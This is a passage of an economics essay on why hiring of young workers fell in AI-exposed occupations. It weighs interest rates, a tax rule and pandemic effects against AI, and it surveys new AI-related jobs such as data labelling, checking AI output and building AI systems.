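The pandemic surge explains the decline of 2022 and 2023 better than it explains the later decline. In the ADP data, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. Young workers have since fallen well below that position.

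Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, which made it more expensive to borrow for projects that take years to pay off, including many software projects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap remains after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

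Their argument from age is weaker. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so the group needs constant hiring to maintain its size. If firms cut hiring in an occupation by a fifth, the youngest group shrinks by about a fifth within four years, while the number of 40-year-olds hardly changes. Any cause of slower hiring in these occupations would hit young workers first. The difference between occupations where AI does the work and those where it assists is better evidence, because high interest rates would not obviously produce it.

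Taxes may have affected software jobs in particular. From 2022, US law required companies to spread the tax deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once. Suppose a small company had sales of $1 million and spent it all on developers' pay. It made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of that pay in the first year, so it owed the 21% corporate tax on $900,000, or $189,000. The rule gave companies a reason to employ fewer developers until 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

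But the tax rule treated junior and senior developers alike, and it didn't affect customer service or most other exposed work. The gap for young workers also kept widening after Congress changed the law. The rule may help explain why developer hiring was weak from 2022 to 2024 and why listings have recovered since, but it can't explain the broader pattern.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs don't establish whether AI caused them. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, its founder said that AI was enabling a new way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such stories as "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs that have other causes. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 would rather attribute its layoffs to AI than admit the mistake to investors.

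The end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates probably account for most of the early fall in software hiring. AI is the best explanation for the part of the young workers' gap that has opened since 2025, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of the other causes.

### Job flows across industries

Esposito and Zhang looked for an effect on total employment by comparing 72 industries according to how exposed their staff were to language models. They used BLS data on the jobs that workplaces added and cut from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026.

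Existing workplaces had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, and new workplaces more than made up for it. This is ordinary turnover, no faster than in 2019–2022. In industries whose exposure was one standard deviation above average, the net loss at existing workplaces was 1.1 percentage points larger, with a standard error of 1.9 and a 95% range from about 2.6 points smaller to 4.8 points larger. New workplaces in exposed industries added no more jobs than those elsewhere.

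Esposito and Zhang show that a gradual effect of AI on payrolls would look the same as no effect. In their model, AI immediately reduces the hours a firm needs for its existing products, but the firm takes time to sell more of them and new firms take time to grow. If the improvement in AI arrived all at once, paid hours would drop by 4.6%. If it spreads over seven years, as AI use seems to be doing, the cuts and the growth overlap, and hours never fall more than 0.23% below their starting level. Employment statistics are far too imprecise to detect a change that small.

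The model's estimates depend on assumptions about how people value leisure and how quickly firms expand, so 0.23% isn't a forecast. Even without those assumptions, a flat total can result from two changes that nearly cancel out.

Late records could also make AI look worse for jobs than it is. The founder of a new company may work alone for a year before hiring anyone, and payroll data don't include that work. If new work enters the records one to three years late on average, the 0.23% dip in the model would show up in the statistics as 0.6% to 1.0%.

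The findings on young workers and on industries can both be true. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 4% of an industry's staff, a 19% shortfall among them is less than 1% of its employment, which Esposito and Zhang's comparison could easily miss. They expect a gradual effect to appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it.

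### Jobs that AI is creating

Official statistics have no category for people who build AI systems. The closest occupations are data scientists and computer and information research scientists. In May 2025, employers had 262,440 data scientists, paid $126,800 on average, and 37,200 research scientists, paid $153,930 on average. BLS expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6% by 2035 and the number of research scientists by 21.8%. Many people in these two occupations don't work on AI, and many of the people who do work on AI are software developers.

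Esposito and Zhang cite a tracker by Revelio Labs, a company that analyses online career profiles. It shows that the number of people in AI-related roles has grown by 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for other roles. This figure is more useful than a count of job advertisements because it counts people who have jobs. But people write their own profiles, so the figure can rise without anyone being hired if someone adds "AI" to an old job title.

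AI also needs data centers. BLS projects that the industry running them, which includes ordinary web hosting and data processing, will add 120,400 jobs by 2035, a gain of about a quarter.

Other jobs arise at firms that want to use AI but don't know how. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a graduate, Jack Zemke, whom a civil engineering firm hired to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. He spent a year there before moving to an AI company. Graduates increasingly find work at smaller businesses like the engineering firm rather than at the technology giants. These jobs are another example of co-invention, since someone has to work out what a general technology can do for a particular firm.

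New companies may create more such work. Studies cited by Esposito and Zhang find 10% to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. One finds that this growth extends beyond the usual centres of venture capital. The new firms are small and haven't yet measurably increased the number of payroll jobs.

#### Checking what AI produces

Most checking of AI output is done by people in existing jobs. A developer who used to write code now checks code written by an AI system, and official statistics still count that person as a developer. The closest thing to a separate checking occupation is software testing. It employed 186,740 people in May 2025, at average pay of $111,490, and BLS expects employment to grow 6%.

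Esposito and Zhang's model includes the time people spend on review, and it gives a simple way to see how much checking there could be. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, and checking each one takes a fraction *v* of the time it would take a person to do it, then

human hours per unit of output = 1 − *a* × (1 − *v*).

Take a team whose work used to require 100 hours:

| Tasks done by AI | Checking time, as a share of doing the task | Hours on other tasks | Hours checking | Total hours |
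|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 80% | 5% | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why checking may grow as AI takes on more tasks, then shrink once the results are good enough to need only a glance. Checking never takes up all the hours saved, because then there would be no point in using the AI. To keep the whole team busy, output would have to rise by two-thirds in the second row and more than fourfold in the last. Demand for software has been elastic enough to support large increases before, though cheaper hardware contributed much of the growth.

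#### Labelling data

Companies that train AI models pay people to label examples, write model answers and judge the models' output. Nearly all of them are contractors, so they don't appear in payroll statistics. Esposito and Zhang cite a New York Times report that one supplier pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, and many presumably work part-time. At that rate, the supplier pays nearly $1.5 billion a year, enough for about 21,000 jobs at the average US payroll wage.

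Esposito and Zhang estimate that the industry provides the equivalent of tens of thousands of full-time jobs. Both work at micro1, which sells this kind of data work, so they have an interest in the subject. But they call the total small compared with payroll employment. The figures don't show where the contractors live, and people can do much of this work from any country.

Contractors who work directly for clients may do a little better. On freelance platforms, AI-related projects have larger budgets than similar work because they take more hours, not because they pay more per hour.

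### Could these jobs grow as programming did?

In 1958, four years after a business first installed a computer, the United States probably had fewer than 10,000 programmers. Four years after ChatGPT, data labelling alone employs at least a comparable share of a workforce more than twice as large. Nobody can infer from this how much AI employment will grow, just as nobody could have inferred from the 1958 count that the country would one day employ 1.7 million software developers.

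Programming grew because nearly every firm had to adapt the computer to its own business. About 24% of US employers were using AI in October 2026, so most have not started. If each of them needs months of work on its records, rules and habits, many more people could find jobs like Zemke's. The number of these jobs would also grow if AI led firms to attempt software projects they could not afford before.

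However, AI can do some of this adapting itself, which is the main difference from early computing. A computer in 1958 couldn't interview the payroll staff or write its own instructions, and programmers remained in charge through every improvement in programming languages. An AI agent can read a firm's manuals, write software to connect the firm's systems and correct its own mistakes. The new tasks are digital and often testable, so machines may take them over within a few years instead of a few decades.

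A few companies train the models that everyone else uses, so building models may never employ many people, much as one software package could replace payroll programmers at a thousand firms.

Labelling looks the most likely to be short-lived, for the same reason as keypunching. It could last longer if each new model needs harder examples from people with more expertise. That would change who does the work, since someone who labels photographs may not be able to find a subtle error in a proof.

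Checking code could last longer, particularly where a bank or hospital wants a person to be responsible for mistakes. But good checkers need a lot of experience writing and repairing software, which developers usually gained in the junior jobs that employers are now filling less often. If that continues, experienced checkers will become scarce and expensive in ten or fifteen years. Firms would then have to train beginners again or rely on AI to check its own work.
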